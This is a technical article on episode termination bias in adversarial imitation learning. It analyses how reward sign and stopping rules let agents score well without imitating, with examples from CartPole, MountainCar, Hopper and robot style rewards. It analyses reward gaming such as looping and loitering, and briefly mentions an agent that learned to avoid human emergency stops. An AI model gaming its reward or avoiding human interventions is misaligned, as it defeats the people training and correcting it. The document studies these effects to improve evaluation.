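# Episode termination bias in imitation learning and how it distorts comparisons between algorithms

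## How episodes end and why an imitation learner can profit from it

Episode termination bias occurs when the way episodes end distorts what an imitation-learning algorithm learns or how well it appears to perform. In imitation learning, a program learns a skill from an expert's demonstrations or from human feedback, without a hand-written score to guide it. Researchers mostly test such programs in simulated tasks, many of which stop as soon as a decisive event occurs, such as a robot falling over or a car reaching a flag. If the algorithm's internal reward always has the same sign, the program has a reason to prolong episodes (if the reward is positive) or cut them short (if it is negative), whatever the expert did, and in some tasks doing so is enough to earn a high score.

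### Rewards, returns and the state after the end

Reinforcement learning, the training of an agent by trial and error, describes a task as a Markov decision process. The description has six parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, the probabilities p(s'|s,a) of moving from state s to state s' after action a, a reward r for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the discounted sum of rewards:

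G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one.

This sum has infinitely many terms, but most episodes end. The usual solution, described in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018), is to treat the agent as entering an imaginary absorbing state when an episode ends, where it stays whatever it does and collects zero reward at every step. The zero is harmless when a designer writes the reward by hand, because she can set all the other rewards with it in mind. An algorithm that learns its rewards has no such safeguard. Most of the trouble with episode endings comes from this zero, which, as Kostrikov and colleagues note, many imitation algorithms assign implicitly.

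### Learning from an expert

For many real tasks, nobody can write down the reward. In their paper on the *imitation* software library, Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues (2022) give this as the reason to learn a policy or a reward function from people instead.

Behavioural cloning, the simplest method, treats the demonstrations as labelled data and fits a policy that makes the expert's actions probable, by maximising the average of log π(a|s) over the demonstrated state-action pairs. The agent never acts in the environment during training, so the environment's stopping rule cannot influence what it learns. The method's weakness is that a small error carries the agent into states the expert never visited, where it makes larger errors. Ho and Ermon (2016) observe in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* that cloning tends to succeed only with large amounts of data. It is still the method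 of choice where the data exist. Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, start from a large robot-control model trained this way and use further learning to improve it.

Reward learning first infers a reward function and then trains a policy on it by reinforcement learning. It can infer the reward from a person's judgement of which of two clips of behaviour is better, or from demonstrations, in which case the method is called inverse reinforcement learning. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, stress that many different reward functions explain the same optimal behaviour. The choice among them therefore depends on something other than the data, often the formula that the programmer picked.

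That formula sets the overall level of the reward. If every episode lasts exactly 200 steps (a fixed horizon), adding 5 to the reward of each step raises the return of every policy by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. With a variable horizon, where the length depends on what the agent does, the same addition favours policies that keep the episode going.

### The adversarial loop and its three rewards

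The method at the centre of the subject is GAIL, the generative adversarial imitation learning of Ho and Ermon's title. It trains two neural networks against each other. One is the policy. The other is a discriminator, a classifier that learns to tell the expert's behaviour from the agent's. Write D(s,a) for the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a given pair of state and action came from the expert. (Ho and Ermon label the two classes the other way round, so their D is 1 − D here.)

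In each round of training, the current policy first acts in the environment to produce a batch of trajectories. The discriminator then takes a gradient step that raises D on the expert's state-action pairs and lowers it on the agent's. Next, the policy takes a reinforcement learning step, using a reward computed from D that is higher where the agent's behaviour looks more like the expert's. Ho and Ermon limit the size of this step so that a noisy estimate cannot change the policy too much. If training succeeds, the agent eventually visits the same states and takes the same actions as the expert, in the same proportions, and the discriminator can do no better than output D = 0.5 everywhere.

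Three formulas for turning D into a reward are in common use. With natural logarithms they give these values:

| Reward | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 | always positive |
| log D | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 | always negative |
| log D − log(1 − D) | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 | either |

All three rise with D, so each gives the highest reward to expert-like behaviour. They differ in how the reward for a step compares with the zero that follows the end of an episode. Under the first formula, even a clumsy step earns more than stopping, which creates survival bias, an incentive to prolong episodes. Under the second, even a perfect step earns less than stopping, which creates termination bias, an incentive to end episodes early.

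The algorithm printed in Ho and Ermon's paper uses the positive form. The sign follows from their derivation, which allows only cost functions that are negative everywhere, and a negative cost is a positive reward. This causes no problem in their theory, which assumes that every trajectory runs forever, so adding a constant c to each reward adds c/(1 − γ) to the return of every policy. The assumption does not hold when episodes end and the rewards after that point are implicitly counted as zero.

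The third formula is the reward in adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), introduced by Fu and colleagues. AIRL uses the same training loop as GAIL but structures the discriminator differently. Kostrikov and colleagues point out that its reward is biased early in training, even though it can take either sign. The discriminator easily distinguishes an untrained agent from an expert, so D is low on nearly everything the agent does and the rewards are negative. Agents commonly learn to end the episode to escape these penalties before they have learned to imitate anything.

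### Termination and truncation

Whether the end of an episode should count as a true ending depends on its cause. *Handling Time Limits*, a documentation page for Gymnasium, a widely used collection of test environments, uses "termination" only for an end that is part of the task, such as success, failure or a fall. "Truncation" is an end imposed from outside the task, typically by a time limit that keeps the simulation from running indefinitely.

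The difference between termination and truncation matters because most agents learn from estimates of future return. The value V(s) of a state s is the return the agent can expect from s onward. To update its estimate of V(s), the agent takes one step, receives reward r, arrives in s', and moves the estimate towards the target r + γV(s'). Using one estimate to correct another is called bootstrapping. The target is r alone after a termination, because nothing further can happen, but it should still include γV(s') after a truncation, because the task could have continued.

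In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018) analyze what happens when code records a timeout as a termination. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 per step for balancing a pole, with γ = 0.99. If it can balance the pole indefinitely, an upright pole has a value of 100. But if time runs out and the code records a termination, the target for the same upright pole is 1. The agent cannot observe the remaining time, so it receives conflicting targets for states that look alike, and its estimate settles between them.

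Pardo and colleagues show the effect in a small grid with one goal worth 50 and another worth 20, where each move costs 1 and episodes stop after three steps. The standard agent always heads for the nearer goal, even when too few steps remain to reach it. An agent that bootstraps past the time limit learns to go for the goal worth 50, which is the best policy when time is unlimited. They also trained a simulated one-legged hopping robot in episodes of 200 steps, and with bootstrapping past the limit, it learned to hop for at least a million steps.

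A time limit can also be part of the task, as in a contest over a fixed period. The limit then counts as termination, and the agent needs to observe the time remaining. When Pardo and colleagues let the hopping robot observe this time, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end to gain distance.

Designers have some choice in whether an ending counts as termination or truncation. Gymnasium lists a robot going out of bounds as an example of truncation, but in its pole-balancing task, the episode terminates when the cart leaves the track. This choice can affect what an agent learns even when the reward doesn't depend on it. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) reports an experiment in which an agent learned to avoid a human's emergency stops only because the code recorded them as terminations.

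### What a constant reward can teach

Imagine an agent that receives the same reward c at every step, with no demonstrations and no feedback of any kind. If the episode terminates after T steps, the return is a geometric series:

c + γc + γ²c + … + γ^(T−1)c = c(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, this comes to 9.6c for ten steps, 63.4c for a hundred and 99.3c for five hundred. Because the fraction grows with T, the agent does best by delaying the end as long as it can if c is positive, and by reaching it as soon as it can if c is negative. Changing the size of c but not its sign only rescales the returns, so the best behavior stays the same.

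CartPole and MountainCar, two standard beginners' tasks, match this formula exactly. In CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. According to Gymnasium's *Cart Pole* page, the agent earns +1 for every step, and the episode terminates when the pole leans more than 12 degrees or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre. The current version truncates episodes at 500 steps. In MountainCar, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. According to Gymnasium's *Mountain Car* page, each step gives a reward of −1, the episode terminates when the car reaches the flag on the right-hand hill, and the environment truncates episodes at 200 steps.

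The official reward is a constant in both tasks, with c = +1 in CartPole and c = −1 in MountainCar. Any other constant of the same sign only rescales the reward, so the best policy stays the same. The maintainers of the imitation library conclude in its documentation that an algorithm can solve either task "by learning a single bit: the sign of the reward". With the wrong sign, the best plan in CartPole is to drop the pole at once, and in MountainCar to stay away from the flag.

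The one bit specifies the objective, but the agent still has to search for a way to achieve it. This search is hard in MountainCar, where every episode looks equally bad until the car first reaches the flag by chance. Ordinary reinforcement learning does this search without needing the demonstrations.

Other rewards can also favor longer episodes. Gymnasium's *cart pole* has an option that gives a reward of 0 for each ordinary step and −1 for the step on which the episode terminates. A fall at step T then yields a return of −γ^(T−1), which increases the longer the agent delays the fall. Engineers also use the link between reward and episode length deliberately. Scherer and colleagues want the robot to finish quickly on a set of simulated manipulation tasks, so they give their reinforcement-learning baselines a constant −1 per step and let the simulator's success flag end the episode.

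Learned rewards vary from step to step, so the formula does not apply unchanged, but the incentive to prolong episodes can persist despite considerable variation. With GAIL's positive reward and γ = 0.99, an expert who finishes a task in ten steps, each with D = 0.5, receives a return of 0.69 × 9.6, or about 6.6. An agent that loiters forever with D = 0.1 receives 0.11 per step and a return of about 10.5. Its return is higher even though the discriminator assigns a 90% probability that the loitering is not the expert's. Further training may lower D for the loitering, but it cannot make the reward negative, so ending the episode never becomes attractive in itself.

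### A bias in the algorithm, a leak in the environment

There are two separate faults, and fixing one may not fix the other. The first is a bias in the algorithm, whose reward formula tends to produce rewards of one sign even before it is trained on any data. The second is a leak from the environment. Somebody chose the termination condition with the task in mind, so it reveals part of what the agent was supposed to learn from the expert.

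As the maintainers of the imitation library explain, stopping episodes early speeds up reinforcement learning by pruning states in which the outcome is already decided, such as a robot lying on its back. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the hint that termination gives about the task does no harm, because the agent already has the true reward. The hint can even be useful. In *Arrive and Survive* (2026), agents that learn to reach goals without crashing get their only information about failure from the one-bit signal that the episode has terminated, and a method built to use that signal properly improves both survival and goal-reaching. But the same hint undermines a test of imitation, which is meant to measure what the agent learned from the demonstrations.

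How the two faults combine depends on what the ending means in the task at hand:

| | Episode ends on failure (CartPole) | Episode ends on success (MountainCar) |
|---|---|---|
| Survival bias (rewards always positive) | raises the score | lowers the score |
| Termination bias (rewards always negative) | lowers the score | raises the score |

An algorithm whose bias agrees with the task can therefore outscore an unbiased one without imitating better, and it can score lower than the same algorithm on a task where the end of an episode has the opposite meaning. The maintainers of the imitation library warn of illusory differences between algorithms, and even between two implementations of one algorithm. The effect also occurs beyond toy problems. Kostrikov and colleagues reached about a third of the expert's score on a simulated hopping robot with a constant positive reward and no demonstrations.

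Kostrikov and colleagues also devised a correction for the bias. The maintainers of the imitation library agree that it corrects the bias but object that the stopping rule still leaks information, which every corrected algorithm can now exploit equally well. They recommend fixed-length episodes instead.

Behavioural cloning gains nothing from the leak under either arrangement, because it learns from single transitions and gets no information about how an episode ends. This makes comparisons with it harder to interpret in variable-horizon tasks. Ho and Ermon included cartpole and mountain car among their nine test tasks, and GAIL always did better than cloning on both. Only GAIL trained by interacting with the environment, so only GAIL could learn from the stopping rule, and the scores don't show how much of its lead came from the demonstrations.

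## A three-state example in which the expert earns less than an agent that loops

The earlier calculation, in which a loitering agent outscored the expert, used an assumed value, D = 0.1. Kostrikov and colleagues give a smaller example in which every value of D follows from the data. Even though the discriminator in this example is the best possible classifier, the expert earns less than an agent that steps back once before finishing.

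### Two routes to the goal

The environment has a state 1, a state 2 and a goal that ends the episode. The only move from state 1 leads to state 2. From state 2, the agent can go back to state 1 or on to the goal. The expert follows the shortest route, 1 → 2 → goal, which takes two steps. Another agent follows 1 → 2 → 1 → 2 → goal, which takes four.

Suppose the discriminator trains on equal amounts of data from the two. For any given step, let e be the fraction of the expert's steps that are of this kind, and a the same fraction for the agent. The best estimate of the probability that the step came from the expert is then D = e/(e + a). GAIL's positive reward, −log(1 − D), follows directly:

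| Step | Expert's share (e) | Rival's share (a) | D | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 2 | 1/2 | 2/4 | 1/2 | 0.69 |
| 2 → 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 → goal | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 1.10 |

These rewards look sensible. Stepping back, which the expert never does, earns nothing, and finishing earns the most.

### The two returns

Write r₁ for the reward of the step from 1 to 2, and r₂ for the reward of the step to the goal. The returns are:

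Expert: r₁ + γr₂

Rival: r₁ + 0 + γ²r₁ + γ³r₂

With γ = 0.99, the expert's return is about 1.78 and the rival's about 2.44. Reaching the goal two steps later lowers the rival's return by about 0.02 because of discounting, but collecting r₁ a second time adds 0.68.

The expert wins only if γ²r₁ + γ³r₂ is less than γr₂, which simplifies to

r₁ < ((1 − γ²)/γ) · r₂

At γ = 0.99, the factor in front of r₂ is about 0.02, so the expert would come out ahead only if r₁ were below 0.022, and r₁ is about thirty times larger. A smaller γ discounts later rewards more heavily, but the expert comes out ahead only when γ is below about 0.73. At 0.73, a reward ten steps away counts for about 4% of an immediate one, which makes that γ unsuitable for most tasks that need any planning. Kostrikov and colleagues add that the values of γ for which the method can converge to the expert depend heavily on the task.

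The paper prints the two rewards as 0.3 and 0.477, which are base-10 logarithms. Changing the base multiplies every reward by the same constant, so the ratio of r₁ to r₂ and the condition on γ stay the same. (The paper's training objective also labels the two classes the opposite way from its reward formulas, which the values here follow.)

### Whether further training removes the loop

The calculation holds the discriminator fixed, but in GAIL the discriminator keeps learning, so it might eventually make looping unattractive. The most favourable case for this is an agent that already copies the expert perfectly.

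For such an agent, D = 0.5 on both of the expert's steps, and each earns 0.69. Neither the expert nor the agent steps back, so suppose the reward for stepping back is close to zero. Following the expert earns 0.69 × (1 + γ), or 1.38, while looping once earns 0.69 × (1 + γ² + γ³), or 2.05. The agent therefore has a reason to abandon perfect imitation. If the discriminator instead output 0.5 for every state and action, the theoretical optimum that Fu and colleagues describe, stepping back would also earn 0.69 and looping once would earn 2.73.

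Suppose the agent now loops k times per episode, which gives the discriminator new data. The step from 1 to 2 still makes up half of the agent's data, so D stays at 0.5 there however large k becomes. The step back already earns zero, the lowest reward the formula allows, so only the reward for finishing can change. As k grows, finishing makes up a smaller share of the agent's data and becomes a stronger sign of the expert, so its reward rises to ln(k + 2).

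This rise pushes the agent towards the goal, but it is only logarithmic. At the usual discount factor, γ = 0.99, the correction it gives adversarial training is far too weak to matter. Finishing beats another loop only when the reward for finishing exceeds 34.5, which takes about 10¹⁵ loops per episode. At γ = 0.9, about 25 loops are enough.

### Pooled steps carry no record of episode length

The correction is weak because the discriminator trains on individual steps pooled from many episodes, which preserves how often each step occurs relative to the others but not how many steps an episode contains. The rival moves from state 1 to state 2 twice per episode and the expert only once, but this step makes up half of the data for each, so D = 0.5.

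The usual theoretical guarantee for these algorithms assumes that this omission is harmless. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019) shows that several popular algorithms each minimise a divergence, which measures how far the distribution of state-action pairs the agent visits is from the expert's. GAIL minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence and AIRL the reverse Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. Both are zero only when the distributions match, so an agent that fully minimises either one copies the expert.

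Reinforcement learning, however, maximises the sum of rewards over an episode, while the divergence concerns the average reward per step. Ghasemipour and colleagues connect the two with an identity that holds "if all episodes have the same length T":

expected sum of rewards = T × average reward per step

They prove a second version for episodes that end with a fixed probability at each step, where the agent can't influence the length either. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) cites the result with the same equal-length condition.

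If the agent can change the episode length, T becomes the expected length under its own policy, and the agent can increase the sum by raising either the average reward per step or T. In the three-state example, leaving out discounting, the expert averages 0.90 per step over two steps, for a total of 1.79. The rival averages 0.62 per step over four steps, for a total of 2.48. Because the agent maximises the sum, it favours the rival's behaviour over the expert's, even though the rival is the worse imitator by average reward.

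The original theory of GAIL avoids this problem by working with counts. Ho and Ermon define the occupancy measure of a policy as the discounted number of times it visits each state-action pair, and they cite an earlier proof, by Syed and colleagues, that no two policies share the same one. Without regularisation of the cost function, their method recovers a policy whose occupancy measure equals the expert's. In their setting no trajectory ends, so the counts of every policy add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.99, and converting them into shares loses no information. In the three-state world with zero reward after the goal, the counts add up to 1.99 for the expert and 3.94 for the rival. Training the discriminator on equal batches discards this difference in totals.

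*Arrive and Survive* identifies a related error in another branch of reinforcement learning, where agents learn which future states they are likely to reach. The standard method learns the relative frequencies of future states but ignores how much termination reduces their total, so it overestimates how well the agent will do.

Restoring the visit counts would reduce GAIL's looping but not eliminate it. If the discriminator compared visits per episode, D for the step from 1 to 2 would fall as the agent looped more, and at γ = 0.99 another loop would stop increasing the return after about 70 loops, whereas the expert never loops. Under this formula, the reward for repeating a step can shrink towards zero but never become negative.

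### A general version with an oracle

*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) extends the argument to expert paths of any length. It considers an oracle discriminator that gives a reward R whenever the agent takes the expert's action in its current state, and zero otherwise. An expert whose path takes p steps therefore earns a discounted return of R(1 − γ^p)/(1 − γ).

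The rival follows the expert for p − 1 steps. Instead of finishing, it then alternates forever between an action the expert would not take and one the expert would. The first p − 1 rewards are the same for both and cancel. Measured from the moment they part, the expert has one reward of R left to collect, while the rival collects

γR + γ³R + γ⁵R + … = γR/(1 − γ²)

The rival does at least as well as the expert when γ ≥ 1 − γ², or γ at least 0.618. This condition does not depend on the length of the expert's path. At γ = 0.99, the rival collects almost 50R after the paths separate, while the expert collects R.

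This threshold is lower than the 0.73 in Kostrikov and colleagues' example because the oracle gives every expert action the same reward, whereas the discriminator in their example rewards finishing 1.6 times as much as the first step. The agent that starts as a perfect copy receives equal rewards for both steps, so it also begins to gain from looping at 0.618.

Jena and colleagues assume that a single unrewarded step puts the agent back where it can earn a reward. Real tasks may require a longer detour. If the agent must take m unrewarded steps for each rewarded one, looping still earns more than following the expert when γ^m + γ^(m+1) > 1. At γ = 0.99, this holds for values of m up to 68. The argument fails where the agent has no way back, for example after an irreversible action. Even then, a real discriminator may reward other ways of delaying the end of the episode. Kostrikov and colleagues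 note that where actions are continuous, an agent can make small movements that keep it close to states the expert visited. They add that work on reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to speed up learning, had described this kind of behaviour by 1999.

Implementations usually cap the reward to keep training stable, as Jena and colleagues mention. In the three-state world at γ = 0.99, any cap below 34.5 prevents even the slow correction, because the reward for finishing can never grow large enough.

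### The mirror image: rewards that are always negative

With log D as the reward, the expert earns more than the looping agent, because the step back has D = 0 and therefore a reward of negative infinity. This reward works here because the task happens to be reaching the end quickly.

A different task uses the same map. The expert walks back and forth between states 1 and 2 forever, and the third state is a pit that ends the episode. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks for imitation algorithms, includes a task of this form. An agent that copies the expert perfectly has D = 0.5 and earns −0.69 at every step, so its return at γ = 0.99 is −69.3.

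An agent that jumps into the pit receives a reward of log D for that step and nothing afterwards. The expert never jumps, so D should be low. But if D is 0.01, the reward is −4.6, a far smaller penalty than the agent would get by continuing to imitate. Jumping would be worse than imitating only if D for the jump were below 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about one in 10³⁰. A perfect classifier would output zero, but a neural network trained on a finite set of examples cannot realistically be expected to output a value that small.

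### Why the AIRL reward tends to be negative early on

The AIRL reward, log D − log(1 − D), can be positive or negative, and it handles the original three-state task well. With the discriminator from the table, the agent earns 0 for the first step and 0.69 for finishing, and it receives an unlimited penalty for stepping back. Jena and colleagues use their oracle to argue for this kind of reward.

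The reward causes difficulty when averaged over the agent's own steps. With the best possible discriminator, D/(1 − D) equals e/a, so the reward is log(e/a), which is positive for steps the expert takes relatively more often and negative for steps the agent takes relatively more often. The agent's data contain more of the second kind. Ghasemipour and colleagues show that the average is minus the reverse KL divergence between the agent's visits and the expert's. Because a divergence is never negative, the average reward is at most zero, and it equals zero only when the two distributions match.

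This explains the early negative bias that Kostrikov and colleagues describe, since the divergence is largest when the agent is untrained. Without discounting, the expected return is this negative average multiplied by the expected episode length, so at any given level of mismatch a longer episode has a lower return. When D = 0.1, the reward is −2.2 per step, and surviving another hundred steps lowers the return by about 139 at γ = 0.99.

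Measurements from real training runs fit this account. In *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) recorded the discriminator's estimates of log(e/a) while agents learned a miniature version of Space Invaders. A large share of the values lay between −1 and 0, with a tail reaching about −2. The agents trained on other reward formulas, but under AIRL these values would have been the rewards.

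Chirra and colleagues also compared the formulas on two groups of tasks. AIRL did slightly better than GAIL on simulated robots with episodes fixed at 1,000 steps. On miniature video games with episodes of varying length, AIRL and log D both did poorly. Chirra and colleagues think this was probably because mostly negative rewards led agents to end episodes early. The comparison doesn't isolate that cause, since the games differ from the robot tasks in much more than episode length. The researchers let episode length vary in the games because fixing it made performance much worse.

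### From an incentive to a learned behaviour

The three-state counterexample proves that GAIL with a positive reward need not converge to the expert when episodes can end, even with a perfect discriminator and unlimited data. More demonstrations or a larger network would not solve the problem, because the reward would still be positive during the episode and zero after it ends.

But the calculations concern the best policy for a given reward, which a real agent may never find. The agent changes its policy in small steps while the discriminator also changes, so it may settle on another policy or keep oscillating. Exploration probably strengthens the bias in goal-reaching tasks, since an untrained agent already wanders and has to find the goal by chance. But in a survival task, an agent trained on log D may find the exit within its first few episodes.

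Real discriminators also differ from the ideal ones in the derivations because they generalise between similar states and seldom assign exactly zero probability to anything. Chirra and colleagues found that GAIL gives a substantial positive reward for near-random behaviour, so loitering earns more reward than the oracle argument suggests.

The derivations also cannot show how much of an algorithm's score on a standard benchmark comes from the bias. Measuring this requires an experiment, such as training an agent on a constant reward with no demonstrations.

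## Hopper: a third of the expert's score without demonstrations

Kostrikov and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot and a standard test for learning algorithms. They used GAIL's positive reward formula but never trained the discriminator, so the demonstrations could not influence the agent. The agent still scored about 1,000 points, roughly a third of the expert's score, because of how Hopper ends and scores its episodes.

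### The task and its score

Hopper is a two-dimensional figure with a torso, a thigh, a lower leg and a foot. The agent's task is to make it hop forward by controlling the torque at three joints. According to Gymnasium's *Hopper* page, an episode terminates when the torso drops below 0.7 metres, from a starting height of 1.25, or tilts more than 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees). Either usually means that the robot is falling. An episode also terminates if other positions or velocities reach extreme values. The environment truncates all other episodes after 1,000 steps, which is eight seconds of simulated time.

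Each step adds three terms to the score:

score per step = 1 + forward speed − 0.001 × (sum of squared torques)

The 1 is a bonus for staying upright. Speed is in metres per second, and moving backward counts as negative. Each torque lies between −1 and 1, so the torque penalty never exceeds 0.003 per step, or 3 points over a full episode. An expert that scores about 3,000 therefore gets about 1,000 points for staying upright and 2,000 for moving forward at an average of 2 metres per second.

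These are the rules of the current version. Earlier versions, such as those available in 2018, also gave the bonus on the step when the robot fell, which changes an episode's score by at most one point.

### Training on a constant

Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5 for every state and action, so the reward −log(1 − D) was −log 0.5, or about 0.69, on every step. An agent trained on this reward with ordinary reinforcement learning reached about 1,000 points. It beat behavioural cloning, which had access to the expert's demonstrations.

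The agent could increase its return only by staying up longer. At γ = 0.99, falling after 100 steps yields a discounted return of about 44, and lasting all 1,000 steps yields about 69. Measured from the start of the episode, lasting 1,000 steps instead of 500 adds less than half a point. But the agent estimates future return from its current state, so the incentive to stay up doesn't weaken as the episode goes on. At step 500, falling ten steps later is worth about 6.6, while staying up is worth close to 69.

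The constant reward is also proportional to a term of the official score. Hopper pays 1 per step for being upright, and the untrained discriminator paid 0.69 per step until the robot fell. The agent was in effect optimising the real score with the speed and torque terms removed. The table compares four possible behaviours, ignoring the torque penalty:

| Behaviour | Steps | Average speed (m/s) | Return from constant reward | Hopper score |
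|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls early without moving forward | 100 | 0 | 44 | 100 |
| Moves forward, then falls | 500 | 1 | 69 | 1,000 |
| Stands still | 1,000 | 0 | 69 | 1,000 |
| Hops like the expert | 1,000 | 2 | 69 | 3,000 |

Standing still for a whole episode would earn almost exactly the agent's score. The paper does not describe how the agent moved, so we can only infer that it learned to stand, and the second row shows another way to reach 1,000 points. Standing is the simpler explanation because nothing in the training reward favoured moving forward.

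The score therefore depended on two choices by Hopper's designers. Ending the episode when the agent fell gave it an incentive to stay upright, and the bonus awarded points for doing so. If the score had counted only forward distance, an agent that stood still would have scored zero.

### An uneven contest with behavioural cloning

Kostrikov and colleagues conclude that a GAIL agent's performance is hard to attribute to its learned reward, because reinforcement learning can often solve the task with any positive reward. This matters most in comparisons with behavioural cloning, which cannot exploit the stopping rule. The maintainers of the imitation library note that DAgger, a variant in which the expert labels states the learner visits, cannot exploit it either. Some of GAIL's lead over either method on Hopper may therefore come from the stopping rule.

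The setup put cloning at a second disadvantage. Following Ho and Ermon, Kostrikov and colleagues used four expert trajectories and kept only every twentieth step, which left about 200 state-action pairs. They did this to make imitation harder, and they note that cloning is competitive with GAIL when it has the full trajectories. The constant-reward agent beat a policy cloned from this reduced data, and the result may not hold against one cloned from the full trajectories.

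Hopper's scoring can also rank a worse imitator above a better one. Suppose a cloned policy hops exactly like the expert for 300 steps, then makes a small error and falls. At 3 points per step, it scores 900. A robot that stands still for the full 1,000 steps scores 1,000, although it has copied none of the expert's hopping. The fall is a real failure, and a test of robustness should count it. But a reader who takes the score as a measure of imitation would wrongly conclude that the robot standing still had learned more from the expert.

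This doesn't show that GAIL's advantage over cloning is spurious. GAIL also learns from the demonstrations, and it gains a legitimate advantage from practicing in the environment, where it learns to recover from its own mistakes.

### How far the result extends

The experiment shows how many points an agent can earn on Hopper from the stopping rule alone. It does not show that a third of GAIL's score comes from survival bias, because a GAIL agent with a trained discriminator could also learn to stay up by copying the expert. Subtracting 1,000 from GAIL's score would therefore not isolate what it learned from the demonstrations. The experiment does show that a score of 1,000 on Hopper is not evidence of imitation, and that an agent needs more than the stopping rule to learn to move forward.

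The fraction is also specific to Hopper, where the bonus makes up about a third of the expert's score. With a larger bonus or a slower expert, standing still would earn a larger share of the expert's score. The imitation library's documentation gives HalfCheetah, another simulated robot, as an example of a task whose episodes naturally have a fixed length. An agent can't learn anything from a constant reward in such a task.

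The result also doesn't carry over to other reward formulas. With the discriminator fixed at 0.5, an agent trained on log D would do best by falling immediately, and one trained on the AIRL reward would learn nothing. Kostrikov and colleagues report that even GAIL's positive reward failed completely when a simulated robot arm had to finish its task quickly.

Some of the paper's results may not be reproducible. In *Submission for issue #63*, the GitHub user vluzko (2019) submitted a replication of the paper to a reproducibility challenge. One reviewer wrote that the replication showed the paper's "reward function claim" to be invalid and the corresponding figure not reproducible. The reviewer did not name the figure, so the objection may concern a different experiment. Another reviewer noted that the replication used only one random seed, whereas Kostrikov and colleagues used ten. This is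 weak evidence against the Hopper result, but it is a reason not to rely on the exact fraction of one third. The incentive to stay up follows from the arithmetic, so the replication only casts doubt on its effect in a real training run.

### Style rewards for legged robots

Many roboticists now train walking robots with a method derived from GAIL called adversarial motion priors (AMP), which Peng and colleagues introduced in 2021 for animated characters. The discriminator compares short stretches of the robot's motion with recordings of people or animals. Its output becomes a "style reward", which the designers add to a hand-written task reward, such as one for moving at a commanded speed.

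The style reward often has the same one-sided form as GAIL's. The version in *Towards Adaptive Humanoid Control via Multi-Behavior Distillation and Reinforced Fine-Tuning* (2025) is

style reward = α × max(0, 1 − (d − 1)²/4)

where d is the discriminator's output and α a positive weight. Lessa, Boukheddimi and Kirchner (2025), in *Unlocking the Potential of Soft Actor-Critic for Imitation Learning*, use a reward of the same shape and train their discriminator to output 1 for recorded motion and −1 for the robot's. Motion that looks recorded then earns the full α, and motion that looks nothing like the recordings earns zero. A discriminator that cannot tell the two apart outputs about 0, which pays 0.75α on every step. An untrained network whose output stays near 0 would pay about the same, much as the untrained discriminator did on Hopper.

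If an episode also terminates when the robot falls, the style reward creates an incentive to stay up regardless of style. But a walking robot's total reward usually includes other incentives to stay up, which many designers add deliberately. *T-GMP* (2026) combines its style reward with a termination term weighted at −200. *Unified Walking, Running, and Recovery for Humanoids via State-Dependent Adversarial Motion Priors* (2026) subtracts a penalty for falling. That robot also learns to get up again, so at least some of its training presumably continues while it is on the ground.

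Some designers add the constant itself. *HuMBLE* (2026), a method for training humanoids from human motion, adds a fixed positive reward at every step to discourage early termination and keep the total reward positive. *Design and Control of a Bipedal Robotic Character* (2025) uses no discriminator and rewards the robot directly for matching a target pose. Its episodes end when the head or torso touches the ground, and early in training its survival reward keeps the agent from trying to end episodes this way. Both projects use survival bias deliberately because the designers want a robot that stays up, and it makes little difference to them whether the robot learned this from the recordings.

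The bias becomes a problem when researchers use their results to argue that one imitation method is better than another. Lessa and colleagues, for example, used AMP with two reinforcement learning algorithms to train a simulated four-legged robot on recordings of a dog. They found that soft actor-critic (SAC) earned a higher discriminator reward than the more common proximal policy optimisation (PPO), and they take this as a sign of closer imitation. Their list of task rewards has no survival bonus or termination penalty, and they include no constant-reward control.

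It is unknown whether survival bias affected that result. The paper does not specify whether episodes ended when the robot fell, or whether the plotted discriminator reward is a total per episode or an average per step. A total, unlike an average, would rise with episode length even if the imitation were no closer. Both algorithms received the same rewards, so neither had the kind of built-in advantage that GAIL has over cloning, though one could still have learned to stay up faster. SAC's joint movements closely matched the dog's, which supports the claim that the robot imitates the dog. The paper reports no such check for PPO, so this match does not help to rank the two algorithms.

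Papers are sometimes unclear about the sign of the reward. *Learning to Walk in Costume* (2025), on a humanoid that has to walk inside a decorative shell, gives the style reward as log D in the text and as −log D in a table. The first would create termination bias and the second survival bias. Anyone who reimplements the method has to guess which is right, and early in training the first could encourage the robot to fall while the second could discourage it.

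Robotics papers often test what an adversarial reward adds. *Hiking in the Wild* (2026) aims to measure how much AMP alone contributes to a humanoid's performance on rough terrain. *ADP* (2026), which applies the adversarial idea to a robot's dynamics, compares its training curve with those of plain reinforcement learning, a hand-written dynamics reward and AMP, but not with that of a constant-reward control.

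If a robot trained with a non-negative style reward does better than one trained without it, the improvement could come from the information in the recordings or from receiving a positive reward on every step. Training a third robot with a constant of similar size in place of the style reward would distinguish between these explanations. If the third robot fell as rarely as the one with the real style reward, the improved balance could not be attributed to the recordings, though they might still explain the more natural gait.

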